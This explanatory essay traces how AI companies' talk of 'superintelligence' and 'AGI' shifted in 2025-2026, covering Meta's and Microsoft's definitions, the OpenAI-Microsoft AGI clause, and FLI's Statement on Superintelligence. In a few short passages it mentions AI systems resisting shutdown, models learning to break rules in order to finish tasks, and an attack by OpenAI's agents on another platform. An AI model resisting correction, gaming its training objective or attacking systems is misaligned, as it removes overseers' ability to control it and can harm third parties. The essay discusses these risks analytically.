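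Zuckerberg also did not discuss what happens when people's goals conflict. One person may want to defraud another, and in the future he described, both would have a superintelligence. Someone other than the user would then have to decide which goals the system will not help with. He did not say who, but if the model runs on Meta's servers, it would presumably be Meta.

The danger Zuckerberg named was that superintelligence could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society" if people chose the wrong purpose for it. Bostrom worried more that people would be unable to control the system at all. Zuckerberg called what "we will direct superintelligence towards" an open question, which assumes that people will be able to direct it.

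### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team on 6 November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had until then barred it from pursuing AGI and capped the size of the models it could train.

Suleyman (2025) began *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* with the ordinary sense of superintelligence. He described AGI as AI that can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond that. He expected such a system to learn how to learn, and so to keep improving until it far exceeded people at "all conceivable activities". This definition is at least as demanding as Bostrom's.

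Suleyman was also much franker than Zuckerberg about the danger. He wrote that because the system would keep improving itself, people would have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity", and that every company and government would have to do the same with its own systems. He said he had met nobody in industry or safety research with a reassuring answer to how they could guarantee this.

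He then explained that Microsoft was instead working towards humanist superintelligence, very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. The systems would be "problem-oriented" and "tend towards the domain specific", with real restrictions on their autonomy. Suleyman (2025) announced the team on Microsoft AI's website the same day in *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, where he defined humanist superintelligence in one sentence as "advanced AI designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". This definition omits both the focus on particular domains and the restrictions on autonomy.

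The limits on a system's domain and autonomy are the two parts that could help an engineer. A system that can only do medicine has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can also write software and run a company, and Suleyman argued that a series of focused systems would be easier to align and contain. A system with little autonomy has to wait for people, which gives them a chance to catch its mistakes. "Controllable" describes the result everyone wants, but not how to achieve it.

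Suleyman's main example was medicine. The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly prints a Case Challenge, in which readers try to diagnose a patient from a description of the symptoms. Suleyman reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, reached 85% on these cases, while human doctors managed about 20% at most and ordered many more expensive tests. He predicted a "medical superintelligence" within a few years, with "expert level" performance across all of diagnostics and strong planning and prediction in hospitals. Expert-level performance would fall short of Bostrom's definition even if medicine were the only field that counted.

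MAI-DxO may also be less specialised than it looks. Suleyman called it an "orchestrator", which usually means a program that coordinates other models. If those models are general-purpose, the system is narrow because of how Microsoft uses them, and they could do different work under another program.

His other two examples were an AI companion for everyone and plentiful clean energy. The companion would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, so it would be very general and much like Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence. The energy work would include new materials and batteries, running power grids and helping to achieve fusion. Only the medical example is clearly limited to one domain.

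Suleyman was more precise in interviews about what Microsoft would give up. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reported that he was willing to sacrifice some capability to keep people in control. For example, he wanted people to be able to control models in language they understand. Models compute internally with long lists of numbers that people cannot read, so requiring readable communication rules out some designs, even if they would perform better.

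In an interview for Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, Mustafa Suleyman said that the project has to be about designing an AI that is "subservient to humans". He also said that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement, and that Microsoft was pursuing it and should be. This is hard to reconcile with his essay, which gives self-improvement as the reason people would have to contain superintelligence forever. He may have meant a slower kind, with people approving each step, but he didn't say so.

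Suleyman's essay came out 15 days after FLI published the Statement. He never mentioned the Statement, though he began by asking what kind of AI the world really wants and wrote of paths "both towards and away from superintelligence". Albergotti noted that the word "superintelligence" was "sure to raise eyebrows" among people who work on AI safety and that hundreds of prominent people had called for a ban the month before, but he did not suggest that Microsoft was responding to them. Neither did Axios, which linked the announcement to Microsoft's renegotiated deal with OpenAI. The deal better explains the date. Albergotti also wrote that Suleyman was discussing his worries about control long before ChatGPT.

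### The definitions side by side

Altman never attached an adjective to "superintelligence", but he gave the German newspaper *Die Welt* an example of it in September 2025, between Zuckerberg's letter and Suleyman's essay. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that within another couple of years AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own", which would "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence".

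This is a looser standard than the one Altman and his co-founders set in 2023. A system could make such discoveries and still be bad at many things that people find easy, and he expected that some of these gaps might remain. His example is also harder to apply than it looks, because a machine finding something first doesn't show that people couldn't have found it.

The table compares these definitions with Bostrom's. Suleyman has two rows because he described both superintelligence in general and the kind that Microsoft wanted.

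| Who, and what they were defining | Breadth of tasks | Margin over humans | Autonomy | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, superintelligence, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly exceeds them | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition |
| OpenAI's founders, superintelligence, 2023 | At least as broad as AGI | "Dramatically more capable" than AGI | Not stated, though OpenAI's charter requires it of AGI | Developers, under an international authority |
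| Altman, superintelligence, September 2025 | Scientific discovery, as an example | Discoveries people cannot make on their own | Not stated | Not stated |
| Zuckerberg, personal superintelligence, July 2025 | Whatever goals a person has | Not stated | Not stated | Each user |
| Suleyman, superintelligence in general, November 2025 | All conceivable activities | Far beyond them | Keeps improving itself | Nobody knows how to guarantee that people would be |
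| Suleyman, humanist superintelligence, November 2025 | Tends towards specific domains | "Incredibly advanced", with no stated margin | Restricted | People, always |

Bostrom defined superintelligence only by how many domains it covers and how far it exceeds humans in them. Zuckerberg didn't say how far it would have to exceed humans, and Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence" sets no clear standard for either. Both men said more about who would be in charge, which Bostrom left out of his definition because it was the problem he was trying to solve.

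A medical system could diagnose illness and plan treatment far better than every living doctor but be unable to do anything else, such as draft a contract or find a bug in a program.

This system isn't a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. It outperforms people by a large enough margin, but only in medicine, and he required virtually all domains. It fails OpenAI's 2023 definition because it can't do most economically valuable work and so is not even AGI. It also falls short of what Suleyman meant by superintelligence in general.

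Yet it could be a humanist superintelligence, as long as people kept control of it. Suleyman called a system like this "medical superintelligence", the kind "we need more than anything". It would not be a personal superintelligence, because it could help with a user's health but not with friendships or creative work. Whether it would count for Altman is unclear from his example. Diagnosing a known disease, however well, is not a discovery, but he might well start to feel that the word "superintelligence" applied if the system found the cause of a disease that no researcher had been able to explain.

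The medical system can therefore be a "humanist superintelligence" without being a superintelligence, just as a toy car is not a car. The Statement would not prohibit it, because the Statement concerns AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, so a person could sign and still want Microsoft to build the best diagnostic machine it can.

But Suleyman wrote only that his systems would "tend towards" specific domains. A general system that far exceeded people at nearly everything could also count as humanist if people somehow kept it under control, and it would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The phrase "humanist superintelligence" therefore covers both a specialised medical tool and a far more dangerous general system.

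### Whether the adjectives describe real limits

A sceptic would say that adjectives such as "humanist" make superintelligence sound safer without making the technology safer. Suleyman defined humanist superintelligence as AI that "always" serves people, so a Microsoft system that escaped control would not meet the definition. Humanist superintelligence is therefore safe by definition, but the definition gives engineers little help in building it. Zuckerberg similarly described a superintelligence that does what its user wants, but did not explain how Meta would make it do so.

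The defence is that companies can choose what to build, and some of Suleyman's conditions describe such choices. Outsiders can check whether a system works in only one domain, waits for approval and sends messages that people can read. These choices also have drawbacks for the company, which a mere slogan would not. Axios pointed out that Microsoft's approach might prove costlier or less efficient than its rivals', and Suleyman himself worried that developers of less safe systems could move faster. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he also promised to stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us". He thought this should be obvious but called it "kind of a novel position in the industry".

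Albergotti's view of Microsoft's motives falls somewhere between the two. He believed that Suleyman's concern about safety was genuine, but noted that Microsoft's business customers had a similar need. He wrote that they would be happy with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability", because they can't leave important work to unpredictable software. On this view, the limits are real, but they describe a dependable office product, and "superintelligence" is an odd word for that.

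Zuckerberg's letter contains little that can be checked against what Meta did later. The word "personal" describes who the superintelligence is for, and a company can give almost any system to individuals. His only commitment about the technology was to be careful with open source, which Meta could do whether it published most of its models or none of them.

Microsoft committed itself to more, describing the superintelligence it wanted as "domain specific". Some of the new team's models were specialised. At Build, Microsoft's developer conference, in 2026, Suleyman announced seven models, and TechRadar listed images, voice and transcription among their uses. But the seven also included MAI-Code-1, which writes software, and MAI-Thinking-1, the company's first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer, and developers use them on many kinds of problems.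 Suleyman still said that a philosophy of putting humanity first motivated Microsoft's "superintelligence efforts". By 2026 Microsoft was building much the same range of models as its competitors, but none of the seven was a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, so it could still restrict its most powerful systems to single domains later.

The other part of the 2025 essay, control, has held up better. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which Suleyman called a constitution of sorts. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) gives three of its main rules:

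- A model must never resist correction or shutdown.
- It must communicate in ways that people can understand.
- It must treat any violation of the code as a failure.

The last rule deals with a known problem in training, which is that a model rewarded only for finishing its task can learn to break rules that get in the way. If every violation counts as a failure, the model gains nothing by finishing the task dishonestly. Suleyman was thinking of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on another company's platform, which he called "a warning shot".

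The rule about communication matches what he told Albergotti ten months earlier, when there was no code and he had little reason to mention the subject unless he meant it. This consistency is the best evidence that "humanist" meant particular design choices from the start.

In the draft, "humanist" also describes how much people and machines matter, a meaning it barely had in 2025, as well as which of them is in charge. Microsoft now asserts that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the ideas that models might deserve welfare or have rights. Reuters contrasted this with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in which the company says it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude could have moral status.

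Microsoft left "superintelligence" out of the title of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, but not out of the text. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026), the draft predicts that "superintelligent AI systems" will surpass human performance in most tasks within the next decade, and describes containing, controlling and aligning "such a powerful force" as one of humanity's greatest challenges. If MediaPost's paraphrase is accurate, this is a lower threshold than in 2025, when Suleyman wanted superintelligence to go far beyond people at everything. "Most tasks" is closer to OpenAI's definition of AGI. Microsoft uses the friendlier phrase "humanist AI" for what it wants to build, and keeps "superintelligent" for something that people may struggle to control.

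The draft is still weak evidence about how Microsoft's systems will behave. Suleyman said the company would use the code in training only after a six-week public comment period. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page code will guide models from 2027 onwards. Training must also make the models follow the rule against resisting shutdown, and Suleyman wrote in his 2025 essay that nobody could yet guarantee that it would. The three rules limit how a model behaves but not how capable it is, so Microsoft could follow all of them and still build a system that meets Bostrom's definition.

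## Why companies changed their words

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta needed to build general intelligence. By July he was writing about personal superintelligence, although Meta's models had disappointed in the meantime. He and other executives may have changed their words for several reasons. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft had attached financial consequences to "AGI", and the term had come to mean too many things. "Superintelligence" may have helped companies hire researchers and raise money, and some executives may have expected to build it. These explanations could all be true, but each implies a different pattern of which companies would switch and when.

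### The AGI clause

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and soon needed more money for computing than a nonprofit could easily raise. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI agreed to license some of what the announcement called its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). A clause let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access if OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause was meant to keep world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company, and "everyone laughed at" it at the time.

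The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* shows that the contract took its definition of AGI almost word for word from OpenAI's charter, which refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. This wording is a poor trigger for a contract, though it may suit a mission statement. In early 2026, the Reuters column *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asked what "most" meant and whether anyone could measure such performance before the system was in use. It compared the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after a disaster. Vague terms in early bonds led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, and the market moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a given place.

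Microsoft and OpenAI tried something similar in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. They added a definition of "Sufficient AGI", under which Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. Microsoft's own maximum was $92 billion at the time, according to The Decoder. The usually quoted figure of about $100 billion is the total for OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, and comes from documents that the technology news site The Information described in December 2024.

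OpenAI and Microsoft's test for AGI required OpenAI's board to determine, using a method Microsoft had approved, that the AI could earn $100 billion in profit. The AI did not have to have earned the money already, so the test still depended on a forecast. Many people left this out and said that the two companies define AGI as $100 billion in profit.

A declaration of AGI would have helped OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that AGI was within sight. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed "AGI hype" and said the real test would be the world economy growing at 10% a year. Both may have meant what they said, but each was also defending his company's position. By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could sell shares to the public, and it needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft wanted the clause removed, and Fortune (2025) reported that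 the company was worried about a premature declaration.

The Decoder reported that one compromise under discussion was to replace "AGI" in the contract with "artificial superintelligence". Microsoft would have gained from the change because superintelligence was further away. The two companies did not adopt it, but it is the clearest case of anyone comparing the two terms for their commercial effect.

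The clause also affected what OpenAI's researchers could safely publish. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI staff had debated whether a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI later. Microsoft could have held OpenAI to a published scale.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced new terms:

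- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with others, though a limit on computing power would apply if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration.

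A declaration was now worth less to OpenAI, but still a great deal, since Reuters put the revenue share at about 20%.

Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, that the old limits on Microsoft's own AGI work were "a big limitation" for a company of its scale. The new deal may explain the timing of the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he announced nine days later, but it doesn't explain the team's name. A ban on building AGI would presumably have covered anything beyond AGI too, and the new terms explicitly allowed Microsoft to pursue "AGI".

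The arrangement lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that let it sell all its products through any cloud provider. Its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Willison took the payment terms to mean that the AGI clause was dead. The journalist Alex Heath agreed in Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, and wrote that OpenAI clearly valued access to other companies' computing power more than whatever AGI meant.

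The clause was probably not the main reason for the new vocabulary, because Meta, Alibaba and SoftBank also changed their words, and nobody has reported such a clause at any of them. It also didn't stop Altman from writing in January 2025, when it was in full force, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The clause gave him a reason to say that AGI was close, which strengthened his bargaining position with Microsoft, but it discouraged him from saying that AGI had arrived.

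### How "AGI" wore out

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. In the early 2000s, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientists Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss adopted the term. According to Voss, they meant a system that could learn to do any cognitive task that "a competent human can". Other researchers set a higher standard of expert-level ability in every field, and OpenAI's charter added economic value to the definition. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said the difficulty of the problem "varies by factors of a trillion" depending on the definition.

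One explanation is that an ambiguous goal is useful while it is far off, because everyone can agree to pursue it. Once the goal seems near, the ambiguity becomes awkward, because no company can prove it has reached the goal and any rival can claim to have done so. If so, every company should have tired of "AGI", with or without a contract, and several executives did say so. Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that it was "not a super useful term". Dario Amodei said he had always thought of it as a marketing term, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, called it "outdated", as Gizmodo reported. Dario Amodei is arguably the most consistent, since in 2024 he had already explained why he disliked the term and chosen another.

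Altman had further to retreat, since OpenAI's head of sales had called her team "AGI Sherpas" and Sutskever had led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" Goldman thought GPT-5 was one of the biggest reasons for the change of mood. OpenAI released it in early August, and many people saw it as an incremental improvement. Others were backing away too. In April, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

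Disappointment with GPT-5 cannot explain the turn to "superintelligence", however. Zuckerberg named his laboratory in June, before GPT-5's release, and Altman called OpenAI a superintelligence research company the same month. Disappointment should also have led companies to use more modest terms rather than promise something stronger than AGI.

*Even the AI companies are tired of talking about AGI*, a December article in The Verge by Hayden Field (2025), listed the replacement terms chosen by Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon, whose term was "useful general intelligence". Field thought they all meant essentially the same thing. She attributed the change to confusion over definitions, the contract, and public fear. Companies had spent years describing how AGI might destroy everything, and for a while this seemed to attract investors. After hunger strikes and the book *If Anyone Builds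 It, Everyone Dies*, a less loaded term became easier to sell.

Amazon's description of its goal, practical AI that makes customers "more productive, empowered, and fulfilled", fits very well with the idea that companies changed their words to avoid frightening people. The choice of "superintelligence" fits less well, because the word is hardly less loaded than "AGI". Bostrom's book about losing control of superintelligence had made it famous. Fear better explains why companies added adjectives like "personal" and "humanist", since a company that wanted the grandest noun available might well add one to reassure people.

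A term can also stop being useful to companies because technology catches up with it. In *The Endless Rebranding of AI*, M. G. Siegler describes how "AI" gave way to "AGI" and then to "superintelligence". If a product on sale already does much of what people expected of AGI, a company that wants to promise more needs another word. Altman came close to saying this in late 2025. According to Reuters, he said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Reuters also reported his examples of what would come next, such as a system that did the job of US president better than a person. This explanation accounts for the move to a more ambitious term, whereas the GPT-5 explanation does not.

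Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, less charitably told Goldman that calling AGI a useless term was a way to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Lawmakers do find it hard to regulate something that nobody can define. But a company that was mainly trying to escape their attention would not put "superintelligence" in the name of its AI lab, as Meta had just done. Tegmark's charge fits what Altman said in August much better than what Altman and Zuckerberg had said in June.

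### Researchers and investors

Few people can lead the training of a top model, and in 2025 most of them already had well-paid jobs. To hire them, a company had to offer something their employers did not. By using the word "superintelligence", a company signaled to researchers that its new laboratory was aiming at the field's largest goal, not at better chatbots for a social network. If this was the purpose of the name, companies that were behind or just starting should have been the most eager to use it.

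Meta was behind and spent heavily to catch up. It paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI that came with Alexandr Wang, and some of its pay offers were rumoured to be $100 million. These sums show how badly Meta wanted the people, but they are weak evidence that the name attracted anyone. They could even be evidence against it, since a company with an irresistible mission could have paid less. However, a researcher with several enormous offers may well choose between them for reasons other than money.

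Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for the companies investing in them. He was explaining why academics and industry leaders disagree so sharply about AGI. His observation suggests that a laboratory named after superintelligence might attract the same optimists, whom Meta and Microsoft were trying to recruit.

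Investors are a separate audience. Goldman wrote that talk of AGI had helped OpenAI to raise billions. Sutskever's SSI is a clearer case, because it raised billions of dollars with no revenue or product, only a goal and a name that stated it. But its investors were also betting on Sutskever himself, and nobody can say how much they would have invested if the company had a less ambitious name. Meta, by contrast, could pay for its laboratory with advertising revenue. Zuckerberg needed shareholders to accept the spending, which is easier than persuading outside investors to provide the money.

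Shay Boloor, chief market strategist at Futurum Equities, told Goldman that the move away from AGI talk was "very healthy" because markets reward execution, not vague narratives about "someday superintelligence". SSI's investors evidently disagreed with him.

At least one large investor may still have cared about the older term, AGI, half a year after Altman called it not very useful. When OpenAI raised $110 billion in early 2026, part of Amazon's contribution may have depended on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI, according to a report in The Information that Reuters cites.

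### Whether executives believed it

Goldman and Kahn called superintelligence "better marketing than science" in November 2025, arguing that none existed and that scientists disagreed about whether current methods could produce it. But an executive can sincerely expect something that does not exist yet. If executives used the word because they believed superintelligence was coming, they should also have used it in private and before it became fashionable.

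OpenAI's record fits this fairly well. In 2023 its founders wrote about superintelligence to propose international inspections, and the company formed a team to prevent it from causing human extinction. Field observed that such warnings had seemed to attract investors, so they are weaker evidence of sincerity than they would be if they were bad for business.

Tegmark's accusation supports the explanation from belief. He said it was smarter for companies to talk about AGI "in private with their investors". If they were doing that, they still had the goal and were only being careful about who heard them.

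Progress since then also makes it more plausible that executives believed what they said. Altman forecast in June 2025 that AI would work out novel insights in 2026. Amodei had described a system that could prove unsolved theorems and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that had been open for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Executives see their own models months before the public does, so in 2025 they may have been describing what they saw coming. Not all their forecasts were good, though. Altman had said in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025, and Elon Musk had given 2025 or 2026.

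The technology analyst Benedict Evans said in *‘It’s missing something’* (2025), a Guardian article about the race to AGI, that nobody had a theory of why generative models work so well or of what it would take for them to reach AGI. He compared the industry to an Apollo programme whose engineers did not know how far away the moon was and hoped to get there by making the rocket bigger. His description of the theory was fair, but it gave less reason to expect failure, because engineers can sometimes tell that a bigger rocket goes higher without knowing why.

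Companies' expectations of AI do not easily explain which word they chose. Amodei expected a machine that would outdo Nobel laureates in most fields to arrive as early as 2026, but he called it "powerful AI" rather than "superintelligence".

### The argument to end all arguments

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, asked who benefits from talk of AGI rather than what executives believed. Its 2025 critique calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other aim.

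AI Now's example is a remark by Schmidt about climate change. Data centres use a lot of energy, which is normally a reason to build fewer of them. Schmidt argued that the world should build more, because people are not organised to solve climate change by coordinating and AGI has the best chance of solving it. Any harm from AI can be excused in this way, since a sufficiently capable machine could in principle repair whatever damage people did while building it. Earlier enthusiasts for technical fixes had to explain how the fix would work, but according to AI Now, they no longer have to when the fix is AGI.

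AI Now also argues that AGI talk protects investment and changes who counts as an expert. If AGI is always just ahead, companies always have a reason to buy more computing power, which favours the few that already have it. Nurses and teachers know how AI works in practice on a ward or in a classroom, but AGI talk presents them as people the transformation will happen to rather than as experts. Even technical experts can overreach outside their own field. AI Now cites a paper in *Nature* reporting that an automated laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists later found systematic errors in the analysis.

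One precedent is the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. It promised general advances in AI and drew support from fear of Japanese competition, but it failed by its own standards.

Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that AGI deserves serious thought even if Altman and Amodei are too optimistic and it arrives much later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman more bluntly that some companies are explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human, and "whatever you call this, it's dangerous". Neither man denied that companies profit from the talk, but both argued that a claim can be true even when it benefits the person making it.

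AI Now's argument that the claim was false has held up less well than its argument about who benefits. It cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. There is no agreed test for AGI, so nobody can say that these researchers were wrong, but AI has since done many things that nobody would have expected from AI Now's description of "shallow" models. The argument about who benefits does not depend on the forecast, because Schmidt's reasoning about data centres would be just as hard to argue with if AGI were two years away.

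Talk of AGI may not end debate, either. The hunger strikers Field described had heard the companies' claims and were objecting to them. AI Now responds that warnings about extinction also make AI seem all-powerful, and that they limit debate to whether to speed up or slow down while other arguments go unheard. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly worried that claims of imminent AGI could obscure what AI is already doing to society. This is plausible, but AI Now supports it with examples rather than measuring whether attention to AGI reduces attention to anything else.

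### Testing the explanations

Comparing companies helps to separate the causes. The table covers seven of them as they stood in late 2025.

| Company | Preferred term | Known contract that depended on AGI | Relied on outside investors | New AI laboratory or team since mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI and superintelligence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Yes | No | Yes |
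| Meta | Personal superintelligence | No | No | Yes |
| SSI | Safe superintelligence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | No | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | No | No | No |
| Amazon | Useful general intelligence | No | No | Hired the founders of a start-up, Adept |

Neither a company's contracts nor its need for capital predicts whether it adopted the word "superintelligence." Anthropic raised billions of dollars, some of it from Amazon, without adopting the word, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the term was mainly a way to raise money.

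The last column explains the choice of words better. Microsoft, Meta and SSI were starting something new and had to persuade people to join, and all three chose "superintelligence". Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had well-known laboratories full of researchers, and they kept their existing terms. This gives some support to the idea that companies chose the word to help them recruit, but seven companies is a small sample, and Amazon was also building a team when it picked the most modest phrase.

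OpenAI is hard to classify, mostly because Altman never really gave up the term "AGI". He called the term not very useful in August 2025, then said later that year that OpenAI had built AGI. In early 2026 he told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim. He made the last two remarks after the October deal, under which a declaration of AGI had no effect until a panel verified it, so he could speak casually. In the CNBC interview he was explaining why OpenAI no longer signed deals that would end when it reached AGI.

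## The Statement on Superintelligence and who signed it

By autumn 2025, so many companies had announced that they were building superintelligence that FLI could begin a campaign against it by citing the companies' plans. FLI published the Statement on 22 October. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is time-stamped 4:01 a.m. UTC that day, 12:01 a.m. in New York, so FLI had presumably briefed reporters beforehand.

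### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* consists of a preamble and one 30-word sentence. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until there is a broad consensus among scientists that development "will be done safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in".

A prohibition, unlike a pause, has no end date. When a six-month pause runs out, anyone who wants to extend it has to make the case again, whereas under this conditional prohibition, the people who want to build superintelligence would have to make the case for starting. They might not succeed even if both conditions were met, because the signatories ask only that the ban not be lifted sooner and do not promise to support lifting it then.

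"Development" covers more than release, so a company that trained a superintelligence and used it only internally would still break the ban. Setting the limit that early makes sense because a system that people could not control might do damage as soon as it ran. But developers don't know exactly what a model can do until they have trained it, so somebody would have to decide beforehand which projects might produce a superintelligence. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took the sentence to cover any action with a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. On this reading, most work on AI could continue, though somebody would still have to estimate that chance.

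The scientific consensus would have to be a prediction based on theory and weaker systems, because the ban forbids building a superintelligence that scientists could examine. Scientists would also have to agree on both safety and control, since a machine could have one without the other. A machine might be safe but not controllable if it treated everyone kindly but ignored attempts to switch it off, and most people would not call a controllable machine safe if it perfectly obeyed a dictator.

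The public could reject superintelligence even if every scientist trusted it. The preamble lists extinction and loss of control among people's concerns, but also "human economic obsolescence" and loss of dignity, which could remain concerns even if engineers made the machine controllable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, remembered hearing things there like "We need to sell the public on AGI", according to thezvi. The worry was that people would otherwise be angry and not let the company build it. FLI did not say whether public agreement won through a company's sales campaign would count as buy-in.

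FLI also did not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, what share of them would make the consensus broad, or what vote or poll would establish public buy-in. Nor did it specify which jurisdictions' laws would contain the prohibition. The text leaves unclear whether the ban should end if Americans came to support superintelligence but Europeans did not.

Readers interpreted the call for a prohibition differently. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, a repost from an AI newsletter, said the statement demanded that governments act. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs*, said it called on the laboratories to halt. A signatory writing in Asia Times called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban", although the word "global" does not appear in the statement. Max Tegmark, FLI's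 president, told reporters that he wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until "the U.S. government just steps in", according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*.

Some of the best-known people involved disagreed about whether the statement was a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His comment appears in FLI's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (2026), in which Tegmark says that "experts want to ban it". (The press release is now dated 27 March 2026, but FLI issued it at the launch.) Tegmark's word fits the text better, because Russell described the safety requirement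 but left out the public, who could keep the ban in force however good the safety measures were.

### The companies' word and FLI's definition

FLI's statement opposes a goal that the companies had set themselves. The preamble briefly praises AI tools, then notes that many leading companies "have the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade". This was accurate, since OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba had all announced the goal, and Altman had said in September that it could be reached within five years, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), an AFP report. FLI was also right to write "many" and not "all", because Anthropic and Google DeepMind preferred other terms for what they were building.

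By October 2025, FLI could cite companies' own announcements as evidence that they were trying to build superintelligence. A few years earlier, a campaigner who wanted to prohibit it would first have had to persuade people that anyone was seriously trying. The companies also used the word "superintelligence" in their own publicity, which made it hard for them to object to the term.

But FLI supplied the definition itself, describing the companies' goal as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is about as strict as Bostrom's definition, and few companies had promised that much in public. Zuckerberg had not said how far personal superintelligence would exceed people, and the example Altman gave in September was of scientific discoveries. Because FLI's definition is stricter than these corporate uses of the word, a company could say that its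 own "superintelligence" is not the kind the signatories want to prohibit.

FLI used a looser definition in its press release, where Hardin defined superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". This drops the word "significantly" and changes "essentially all" to "most". A system slightly better than the best person at 60% of cognitive tasks, and very bad at the rest, would meet Hardin's definition but fall far short of the one in the preamble.

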